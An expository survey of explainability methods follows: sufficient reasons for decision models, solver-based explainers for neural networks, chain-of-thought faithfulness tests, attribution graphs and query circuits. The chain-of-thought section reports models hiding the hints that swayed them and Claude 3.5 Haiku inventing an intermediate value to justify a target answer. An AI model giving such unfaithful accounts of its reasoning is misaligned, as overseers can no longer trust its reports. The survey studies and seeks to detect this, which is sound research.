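The probabilistic problem is even harder for models written as general logical formulas. Wäldchen and colleagues showed in 2021 that deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete. Roughly, this means the search would remain NP-hard even with a device that could instantly tell whether most completions of a set of facts give the right output.

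These are worst-case results, and some models avoid the worst case. The lender's rule is monotone because changing a fact from 0 to 1 never turns an approval into a refusal. Arenas and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding subset-minimal δ-sufficient reasons in monotone decision trees. They also report that modern solvers can handle practical instances of the general problem.

For a neural network, checking whether a given set of facts is enough to fix the decision is NP-complete. Deletion takes one such check per feature, and finding a smallest reason can take exponentially many.

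### What solvers can do with neural networks

Solvers can give guarantees over the whole domain only for very small networks. The deepest network that Gomes and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had six layers of eight neurons. The 2019 method took 9,171 seconds to explain 20 images on that network. Adding the interval arithmetic described above cut this to 2,513 seconds, or about two minutes per image. On a network with four layers of eight neurons, the extra arithmetic made the process slower overall.

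Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, also want a guarantee over the whole domain. They divide the domain into slices, for example by splitting a feature's range at its midpoint, and check every slice. They remove a fact from the explanation only if the output stays the same in every slice, so the guarantee still covers the whole domain. Each check is simpler because some neurons are always active or always inactive within a slice. For a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on heart-disease data with 13 features, slicing three features cut the total time for a fixed set of cases from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds. But on hepatitis data, the time rose from 463 to 626 seconds.

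Without slicing, computing time grows quickly with the size of the network. On a dataset with 14 features, Queiroz and colleagues needed 32 seconds in total for a network with two hidden layers, 150 seconds with three and 6,156 seconds with four. Going from two layers to four added 32 neurons and made the task about 190 times slower.

Larger networks become manageable when the guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of the input. Bassan and colleagues first shrink the network by merging neurons that behave alike. The shrunken network produces a range for each output that always includes the original network's value, so any set of pixels that is sufficient for the shrunken network is also sufficient for the original. If a set fails the check, the solver provides a counterexample, which the explainer tries on the original network. If the original network's output changes, the pixel being tested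 has to stay in the set. Otherwise, the explainer splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for the digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 for the photographs and from 23,504 to 10,235 for the traffic signs. When Bassan and colleagues stopped both methods after 100 seconds on the digits, the explanations averaged 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for plain deletion.

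*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) releases many features at once. This is risky because two features may be safe to release separately but not together. For B, releasing either the past default or the low income leaves the refusal certain, but releasing both allows approval. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on how far each feature could push the output towards a different class. It releases a group of features only if their combined push would be too weak to change the decision.

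Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, which they consider the best existing method. They averaged results only over images that the network could misclassify after small changes, because the empty set is already sufficient for the others. Each pixel could change by at most 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs, which would be 5% and 1% of the full range on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

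| Network | VERIX+, features | VERIX+, seconds | FAME, features | FAME, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster on all four networks, but on one of them its explanations were larger, despite the paper's claim that they are consistently smaller. The features in each explanation are always enough to fix the decision, but some may be ones that could be removed. To rule this out, the explainer has to finish with a slower exact search, which brings the time for the last network to 138 seconds.

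FAME also avoids a circularity in earlier methods. According to the paper, the order in which a method releases features strongly affects how long it takes and how large the resulting explanation is. But choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to show.

### Models that are easier to explain

Another approach is to build a model whose sufficient reasons are easy to find. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs. The lender's rule can also be written as a sum: a clean record adds three points, a high income adds two, and a stable job and a guarantor add one each. The lender approves applicants who score five or more.

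B has no points. If the explainer releases the past default first, B could gain three points, and only one more can be added while keeping the total below five, so the resulting reason has two facts. If it starts with the facts worth least, it can release the job, the guarantor and the income, which together add four points, and only the past default remains. Releasing the facts with the smallest contributions first frees as many facts as possible, so it always finds a smallest reason.

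*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to networks. Its method uses a solver to work out how far each feature could push the total towards a different decision, sorts the features by that amount, and searches the sorted list by repeatedly halving it. The number of checks on the full model then grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. On breast cancer data, the reasons averaged 4 features and took 36 seconds to find, while ordinary deletion gave 16.6 features and took 635 seconds. On FICO HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, the method was slower than deletion (318 seconds against 146) but found reasons with 5.6 features instead of 15.6.

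Bassan and colleagues also tested whether sampling could replace the solver. They tried 1,000 evenly spaced values in place of each solver check, because people usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's contribution at a number of points. Sampling took only about 7 seconds on FICO HELOC and produced shorter reasons, but only 25% of them were actually sufficient, and only 31% on a second credit dataset. The samples had missed narrow peaks and dips in the contributions.

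Additive models cannot represent a rule such as "approve if exactly one of these two facts holds", because the effect of each fact depends on the other. The method also doesn't help with a network that someone has already built another way.

An ordinary sufficient reason guarantees the decision but not how close it was. B's past default guarantees refusal, but it covers both B, who has no points, and an applicant with four points who nearly got the loan. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) strengthens the guarantee by adding a condition on the model's confidence, which in the lender example could be a limit on points. If everyone covered by the reason must have at most two points, the past default is no longer enough. The reason must also include either B's low income or both the missing job and the missing guarantor.

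Deletion still works with this condition, because fixing more facts cannot make the worst case worse. Chagas and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Ordinary sufficient reasons often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the original case, and the stricter reasons corrected this by adding only a few features.

### Where a list of features explains little

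Sufficient reasons are most practical for small models with a few dozen meaningful features, such as some used in lending or medicine. Waiting minutes for an answer is slow for a website but reasonable for someone contesting a refusal. Sufficient reasons can't yet be computed for today's largest models, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that the solvers can't yet handle state-of-the-art networks. Solvers are improving, but the networks in these experiments are far smaller than a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

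With language models, the explainer also has to decide which words can replace a released word, a problem that faster solvers would not fix. If any word can, a handful of replacements could spell out a new instruction, so a sufficient reason might have to include nearly the whole text. If only plausible words can, the guarantee depends on the definition of "plausible".

Even when the computation succeeds, a list of pixels may be hard to interpret. FAME's explanations of traffic signs contain 322 features on average. If those features keep their exact values and the others change by no more than 0.01, the network is guaranteed to keep its answer. The guarantee covers only those values in those positions. It doesn't show that the network recognises rims, though a viewer would naturally conclude that if the highlighted features happened to trace the rim of the sign. If the camera moved slightly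 and the sign shifted by one pixel, many of the values would change and the guarantee would no longer apply, although a person would see the same rim.

"Low income and no guarantor" works better as an explanation because A already understands both facts and can do something about them. Research on images mostly treats fewer features as better, and Boumazouza and colleagues call a smaller explanation "strictly better" as long as it remains sufficient. Explanation size is a sensible measure for comparing two programs that solve the same problem, but cutting a list from 338 pixel values to 322 doesn't make it easier to understand why the network classified the image as a stop sign.

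## How can one answer from a language model be explained?

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask it to justify an answer it has already given. Unlike a list of pixels, the explanation is in words the user already understands. Reasoning models also write a passage of working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) lists models that produce both a prediction and an explanation among the field's emerging approaches.

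A justification written after the answer can't have caused it. The model produces the justification like any other text, by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can write a sensible account of how someone might reach the answer even if it didn't reach the answer that way. A chain of thought, written before the answer, is a better candidate for the real explanation because it is part of the model's input when the model writes the answer.

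### Testing what a model says about its own answer

One test is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes too. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If inserting a mistake into a step doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. Faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Other researchers have used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), probes showed that some models settle on an answer early and then keep generating reasoning that doesn't affect it.

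In a more common test, the experimenter plants a known cause and checks whether the model mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and notes the model's answer, say B. The experimenter then picks another option at random, say D, and asks again, adding at the start that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model now answers D, the hint probably caused the change, and the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. Only cases in which the model switches to D count.

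Models often fail this test. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that Anthropic researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some types of hint. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than comparable models without a reasoning stage. But that experiment used only hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion, and only questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

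What a person learns also depends on whether they read the chain of thought or only the answer. In a keyword count reported in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, open-weight reasoning models mentioned the hint in 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed.

These percentages are rough measures of faithfulness. A keyword count includes any mention of the professor, even one that played no part in the reasoning. Some switches also happen by chance. Suppose a model changes its answer 9% of the time when asked the same four-option question twice without a hint. If those changes are spread evenly over the other three options, the model will switch to the hinted one 3% of the time by chance. If it switches to the hinted option in 30% of cases overall, about a tenth of those switches may have nothing to do with the hint.

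A model's explanation can leave out the hint and still be true. Suppose the lender uses a language model to make its decisions, and a loan officer has written "I'd turn this one down" on A's file. The model refuses the loan and cites the low income and the missing guarantor. If it would have approved A without the note, the explanation omits something that changed the decision. But the model may also have weighed the two facts it cites, in which case the explanation is partial but true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* similarly argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but A would still want to know about the note.

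Some chains of thought are false, though. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, worked backwards from a target answer and made up the value of an intermediate calculation so that its working would reach the target. For example, if the last step were to double a number and the target were 14, the model would write that the number is 7. A reader would see each line follow from the one before, and a keyword search would find nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found the problem by tracing the model's internal computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) turns this kind of check into a method that traces circuits for selected tokens of the reasoning and looks for mismatches between the circuits and the text.

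### Tracing an answer through a more readable copy

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the prompt and updates the lists layer by layer. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's, and blocks of neurons called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each list separately. The neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to many unrelated things.

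*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail Anthropic's method for getting around this, called circuit tracing. The researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs that has far more units, only a few of which are active at a time. A unit often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Researchers call these units features, although they are inside the model, unlike input features such as an applicant's income. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them.

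The substitute is an imperfect copy. For a smaller test model with 18 layers, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original got right with a confidence below 80%. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction at each layer equal to the substitute's error on that prompt. They also take the attention patterns, which record which tokens each head draws information from, directly from the original. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that input. Because the corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original.

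With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here a_s is the source feature's activity and w is the strength of its connection to the target. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection strength of 0.3 contributes 0.6, and the target's total input is the sum of all these contributions. An attribution graph shows the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs as nodes, with the contributions as arrows between them.

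Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. People then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features that play similar roles.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and the model completed it with "Austin". In their graph of this computation, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes a copy of the model, the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from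 a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

These interventions are good evidence that a Texas step exists, because the researchers predicted a specific new answer and got it. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on a medical question. The prompt described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph included features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the main alternative diagnosis.

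The method can also reveal a procedure that would be hard to guess from the answer. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the total. Together, the paths produce 95. If the model described the carrying method taught in school instead, its explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

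### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal estimate by the people who built the method, but if it is roughly right, the graphs would most likely not have given a satisfying explanation of an arbitrary answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The published examples come from the successes, so on their own they make the method look more reliable than it is, and even they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

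Part of the loss comes from the copy, which for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7% with an average of 235 features active per token. Pruning the graph adds to the loss. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness, which is roughly the share of the influence on a graph's important nodes that the graph accounts for. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default setting cut it to 55 nodes and 0.70, and heavier pruning cut it to 27 nodes and 0.58. The published diagrams are simpler still. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but obvious parts such as "this is a maths problem".

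The copy may also compute the right output differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to a copy and the original, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the effects point in the same direction. The differences grew much larger over later layers. The tests on individual examples are also lenient, because the researchers usually alter whole groups of features, try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect.

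The method's most serious gap is that it doesn't explain attention patterns. It takes these patterns from the original model, so it can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for its answer, "B", shows mainly that the model took the letter from the option marked "B". It doesn't show the more important step, how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

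In other cases the corrections prevent an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware, with the letters scrambled, and it refused. Almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were corrections, which nobody can interpret, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and it may invent a fact because something has switched them off. To explain the invention, a researcher has to suspect that an inactive feature matters and add it to the graph.

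Later work has mostly made the method easier to use and more widely available. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reduces the human work of grouping and labelling nodes, and *ADAG* (2026) automates both steps, using the model's own neurons in place of a trained substitute. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that processes images, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *WASD* (2026) applies the idea of a sufficient reason to the inside of a model by looking for neurons that form a sufficient condition for one output. But *ADAG*, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* still treat the attention patterns as fixed,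 so their methods would also have difficulty with the question about the war.

### Finding the connections behind one answer

In *Query Circuits*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wu and Barez (2026) search the original model instead of a copy. They treat a transformer as a network whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges each carry the output of one node to a later one. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model with about a billion parameters, has 386,713 edges. A query circuit is a small set of these edges that, on its own, comes close to reproducing the model's response to one question.

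To find which edges matter, Wu and Barez corrupt them, which is a form of ablation. In one of their test prompts, Amy and Laura get a snack, Laura decides to give it to someone, and the sentence stops just before the name. The right continuation is "Amy". In the corrupted version, Nicholas decides to give the snack away, so nothing in the sentence favours Amy over Laura. The experimenter runs the model on the original sentence but makes one edge carry the value it has in the corrupted version. The edge's score is the resulting change in performance:

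$$a_e = L\big(M(q\mid do(e\leftarrow e'))\big)-L\big(M(q)\big).$$

M is the model, q is the original prompt, and do(e←e′) means replacing the value edge e carries with its corrupted value. L measures performance, here as the logit of "Amy" minus the logit of "Laura". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. If this difference is 3 and corrupting one edge reduces it to 1, the edge's score is −2. An irrelevant edge scores 0 because corrupting it doesn't change the difference.

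Testing the edges one at a time takes two runs of the model per edge, or more than 770,000 runs for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On GPT-2 Large, an older model, Wu and Barez needed about five hours to find the circuit for one prompt this way. They therefore use gradients, which estimate how a small change in each edge would affect the output. The method averages the gradients at 20 points between the corrupted prompt and the original, and scores every edge at once in under ten seconds. A program then keeps the highest-scoring edges, up to the number the researcher chose.

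What a circuit explains depends on the corrupted prompt. For exam questions, Wu and Barez replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and leave the options unchanged. The high-scoring edges then connect the question to the options. An earlier benchmark instead changed the labels from letters to numbers, which yielded mostly edges that match labels. Lipton's point about contrasts applies here too, because each circuit explains why the model responded differently to the original prompt than to the corrupted one.

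### Why a single prompt gives a noisier result

Researchers have mostly used this procedure to explain a skill, such as working out who receives the snack, by averaging each edge's score over many prompts that need that skill. On GPT-2 Small, a circuit of 1,000 edges found this way recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance across the set of prompts. When Wu and Barez built a separate circuit of the same size for each prompt, the circuits recovered less than 50% on average.

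Averaging scores over many prompts helps because it cancels noise. Suppose one edge contributes 0.5 on every prompt, while another contributes nothing but gets a random score with a typical size of 1. On a single prompt, the useless edge can easily score higher. Over 1,000 prompts, its average shrinks to about 0.03, while the useful edge still scores 0.5. When there are hundreds of thousands of edges, many useless ones can rank highly on a single prompt.

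The other difficulty, which would remain even without noise, is that two edges may carry the same information. Both would then score zero, because corrupting either one alone changes nothing, even though corrupting both changes the answer. B's past default and low income were related in the same way. Computing the scores of all combinations exactly is NP-hard.

The results were poor on exam questions. For astronomy questions, the standard method's circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did no better than randomly chosen edges until they contained about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model. The model may use a large part of its network to answer such questions, or the method may fail to find the small part that matters.

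### Two scores for the same circuit

To compare circuits, researchers need a score for how well a circuit C reproduces the model M. They run the circuit by letting its edges carry their normal values while every other edge carries its value from the corrupted question q′. The usual measure is the Normalized Faithfulness Score (NFS):

$$\mathrm{NFS}=\frac{L(C(q))-L(M(q'))}{L(M(q))-L(M(q'))}.$$

The denominator is the difference that the real question makes to the model's performance, and the numerator is how much of that difference the circuit recovers. If the model scores 4 on the real question and 0 on the corrupted one, a circuit that scores 3 has an NFS of 0.75. But a circuit that scores 8 has an NFS of 2, and it isn't obvious what recovering 200% of a model's behaviour means.

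Wu and Barez propose Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), which measures how far the circuit is from the model in either direction:

$$\mathrm{NDF}=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q))-L(C(q))}{L(M(q))-L(M(q'))}\right|,\,1\right).$$

A circuit that matches the model's performance exactly has an NDF of 1. The NDF is 0 if the gap between the circuit's performance and the model's is at least as large as the gap between the model's performance on the real and corrupted questions. In the example above, circuits scoring 3 and 5 would both have an NDF of 0.75, and the circuit scoring 8 would have an NDF of 0.

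The paper's first worked example, Query 1, is a question about marketing from MMLU, with a circuit of 5,000 edges. Here L is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The model scores −0.04 on the real question and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores 0.10. So

$$\mathrm{NFS}=\frac{0.10-(-0.16)}{-0.04-(-0.16)}=\frac{0.26}{0.12}\approx 2.17,$$

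$$\mathrm{NDF}=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{-0.04-0.10}{0.12}\right|,\,1\right)=1-\min(1.17,\,1)=0.$$

Wu and Barez give an NFS of 2.15. The difference is small enough to come from rounding the inputs to two decimal places, and the NDF is 0 either way.

The circuit in this example does better on the question than the model does. If all the probability falls on the four options, the correct one gets about 22% from the model and about 33% from the circuit. Because the circuit leans towards the right answer, it can't explain why the model leaned away from it. This overshoot counts in the circuit's favour under NFS but against it under NDF.

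NDF can give a circuit a harsh score when the question has little effect on the model's output. Here the circuit and the model differ by only about ten percentage points, yet the circuit gets the lowest possible score, the same as a very wrong circuit would. But NDF is easier to interpret across many questions, because a few extreme values can't dominate the average.

### Trying ten versions of the question

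Wu and Barez noticed that the scores from a reworded prompt sometimes produced a good circuit for the original prompt when the original's own scores did not. They based a method on this, called best-of-N sampling. For each exam question, GPT-4o writes nine paraphrases. The program scores all the edges on the original and on each paraphrase, builds a circuit from each set of scores, runs all ten circuits on the original question and keeps the one with the highest NDF. This takes about two minutes per question, while the standard method takes about ten seconds.

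On MMLU questions, the best 5,000-edge circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an average NDF of about 0.6. Those edges are 1.3% of the model's connections, hence the claim that 1.3% of the connections recover roughly 60% of the model's performance on a question. The standard method needed about 200,000 edges, or 52%, to reach the same score. The earlier poor results therefore came largely from the search method and didn't show that the model needs half its connections to answer a question.

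Averaging the scores over the ten versions did no better than using the original question alone. Averaging removes noise, but Wu and Barez suggest that it may also lower the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording.

Choosing the best of ten circuits by their score on a question and then reporting that score will make the method look good. To check for this, Wu and Barez took the best of ten random circuits on the astronomy questions. These scored near 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges, so selection alone doesn't explain the result. Adding random noise to the original scores also produced some small, faithful circuits, but paraphrases worked better.

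The method's circuits recovered less of the behaviour of a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where circuits of 5,000 edges (0.3% of the total) had an average NDF of 0.4. Both models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and two sizes are too few to show whether the share of behaviour that a small circuit recovers keeps falling as models grow.

### What the missing 40% could contain

An NDF of 0.6 means that the circuit's performance is off by 40% of the difference between the real and corrupted questions. Whether that matters depends on how close the decision was. An NDF of 0.6 doesn't mean that the circuit contains 60% of the model's reasons, or that the circuit gives the model's answer 60% of the time.

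Suppose the model favours the correct option by 5 on the real question and by 0 on the corrupted one. A circuit that favours it by 3 has an NDF of 0.6 and probably gives the same answer as the model. If the model's scores are instead 1 and −4, a circuit that scores −1 also has an NDF of 0.6. But a negative score means that at least one wrong option has a higher logit than the correct one, so this circuit would choose a wrong answer. It may therefore explain an answer that the model did not give.

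An average also doesn't show how much scores vary between questions. It would be 0.6 whether every circuit scored 0.6 or six in ten scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Someone who wants to explain one answer needs the score for that question. Random circuits have an NDF of about 0.1 to 0.2 on these exam questions, so that range, rather than zero, is the baseline for judging a score.

Wu and Barez illustrate their method with a question about a man with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, who has pain in his legs. The model assigns a probability of 0.81 to option A, the death of bone tissue in the hip, and the circuit assigns it 0.56. The circuit could show a doctor how part of the model supports that diagnosis. The rest of the model's confidence might come from other sound medical knowledge or from a tendency to choose the first option. The circuit can't show which, although the doctor's trust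 in the answer should depend heavily on it.

A high score doesn't ensure that the circuit reveals a bias either. In a test on GPT-2 Small, Wu and Barez took 50 prompts, such as "The doctor said that", on which the model strongly preferred the pronoun that fits the stereotype. For 27 of them, the circuit found from the prompt alone had an NDF above 0.8. When they switched off every gender-related feature they had found in those circuits, the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" fell by 0.066 from 0.544, so about 88% of the bias remained. The reduction was smaller for circuits with lower scores, at 0.038, so NDF does indicate something useful.

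### Working out what the connections mean

The gender test required an extra step because a circuit is only a list of edges, such as the one from the output of attention head 3 in layer 6 to the MLP in layer 8. A list of 5,000 edges is much shorter than a list of all the model's connections, but it has no entries for hips, inflammation or anything else a doctor might ask about.

Wu and Barez use sparse autoencoders to find out what the edges carry. These break up a component's activity into labelled features, much as Anthropic's substitute does. In a circuit of 100 edges for "The doctor said that", the early components mostly carry features related to doctors and medicine. An attention block in layer 4 mixes medical, male and female features and passes them on to many later components. The MLPs in layers 5 and 11 carry male features and no female ones, and no component carries only female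 features.

This gives a rough picture of how "doctor" leads to "he", but it took manual inspection of the feature labels. It also doesn't explain why the MLP in layer 9 carries features related to women when neither of the two components that feed it in the circuit does. Either the circuit omits a connection or the labels are wrong. Wu and Barez acknowledge both possibilities and leave automatic labelling to future work. Attribution graphs are easier to label because their nodes are features that people can label from the start. However, query circuits include the connections that determine where each attention head attends, whereas attribution graphs take these attention patterns as given.

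It is also unclear which list to interpret. Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges for one of the prompts about giving something away: one found by averaging over many prompts, one from the prompt itself, and five from other versions of it. All seven shared 66 edges, which suggests a common core. But the average overlap between circuits from different versions was only about 0.3, measured as the edges two circuits share divided by the edges that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits with that overlap would share about 230 edges. As with B's three sufficient reasons, several explanations can pass much the same test, and the method returns whichever scores highest.

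Query circuits and attribution graphs also explain only one token at a time. This is enough for an exam answer such as "B", but most answers are longer. If a language model wrote A's refusal letter, a researcher could look for the circuit behind the word "unfortunately" or the word "income". Explaining the whole letter would mean tracing hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Wu and Barez report that no one has fully worked out how to combine the results.

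## Does an explanation of a task hold beyond the examples it was built on?

Explaining an answer one token at a time is slow, and a developer often wants to know how a model performs a whole type of task. Most published circuits explain a type of task, and researchers find them by averaging scores over many prompts.

In practice, the prompts define the task, and they may cover much less than its name suggests. A circuit "for addition" may come entirely from sums of the form "10 + 50 =". Averaging also assumes that the model handles every prompt the same way. If the model uses two procedures, the average blends them, and the method includes no check for this.

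### One circuit for two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when a set of prompts contains two tasks, adding two numbers and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list of which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of the boxes. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three circuits, each with 5% of the model's connections, using 600 sums for the first, 600 lists of boxes for the second, and 300 of each for the third. They then ran every circuit on 200 new prompts from each task.

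Their score follows the same formula as NFS, with 1 for a match with the model and 0 for no recovery at all.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the two separate circuits is nearly useless on the other's task, which suggests that the model handles the tasks differently. But the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its connections, 15% are found in the addition circuit but not the entity-binding circuit, 55% in the entity-binding circuit but not the addition circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is largely a combination of the two separate ones, but someone who saw only its scores could easily conclude that Llama uses a single mechanism for both tasks.

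This result depends on the search method. With the method that averages gradients between the corrupted prompt and the original, the mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair. With a cruder method that takes the gradient at a single point, the pattern appeared in only seven of nine combinations. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that mixing can happen without being detectable from the score.

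### Variants of one task

One task may contain several mechanisms, which is a more realistic worry than someone knowingly publishing a single circuit for both sums and boxes. Rai and colleagues therefore also wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The variants differed in wording, number of items, or kind of names. For each pair that differed in one respect, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other.

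Write f(C, D) for the score of circuit C on test prompts D. The circuit from variant i fails to transfer to variant j if

$$f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)>\max(\epsilon_i,\epsilon_j).$$

The borrowed circuit has to score lower than the variant's own circuit by more than a noise margin ε. Each variant's margin comes from scoring the same circuit on pairs of random samples from that variant's test prompts. In 95% of the pairs, the two scores differed by less than the margin, which was typically about 0.06.

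| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient of a gift | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. However, 101 of the 136 come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe one task in two models. Circuits for continuing a sequence transferred every time, so changing the prompt doesn't always matter.

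Other changes have a surprisingly large effect. In the recipient task, circuits found on prompts with names such as "Mary" did not transfer to prompts with labels such as "Person X", or the reverse, in any of the three models. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on prompts with names scored 0.56 on prompts with labels, while a circuit found on the labelled prompts scored 0.83. An explanation of how the model works out who receives the apple would therefore depend on whether the prompt uses names or labels.

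The clearest example comes from entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes. The circuit found on questions about the first box scores only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on questions about the eighth box scores 0.93 on them. Rai and colleagues describe this as one circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but those scores belong to different circuits. In their full results, the first-box circuit scores 0.80 on its own questions, so it falls from 0.80 to 0.27.

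The first-box circuit scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about the second to seventh boxes, so almost all of the drop comes at the last box. A researcher who had checked only the first seven would have had good reason to think the explanation was general. Similarly, suppose the lender uses a language model to read applications, and an engineer studies files that state the applicant's income near the top to explain how the model finds it. The explanation may not hold for files that state the income on the last line.

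The test for transfer counts only shortfalls, so a circuit that overshoots the model still passes. For example, a circuit found on lists of eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two, which means it favours the right answer about twice as strongly as the model does. NDF, which is also lowered by overshooting, would be only 0.02 if calculated from the same average. Some of the 129 pairs that transfer in at least one direction may therefore match the model less well than the table suggests.

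In another respect, the test may be too strict, because the noise margin accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the chance that a second search would find a different circuit for the same variant. Some failures are also narrow. One of the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction fails in one direction because its shortfall of 0.059 just exceeds the margin of 0.053.

### Sorting the examples before searching

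As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. A program first scores every connection on each prompt separately and marks the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score. It then compresses each prompt's marks, which can number about a million, into 20 numbers. A standard clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar numbers, and the usual search then finds one circuit for each group.

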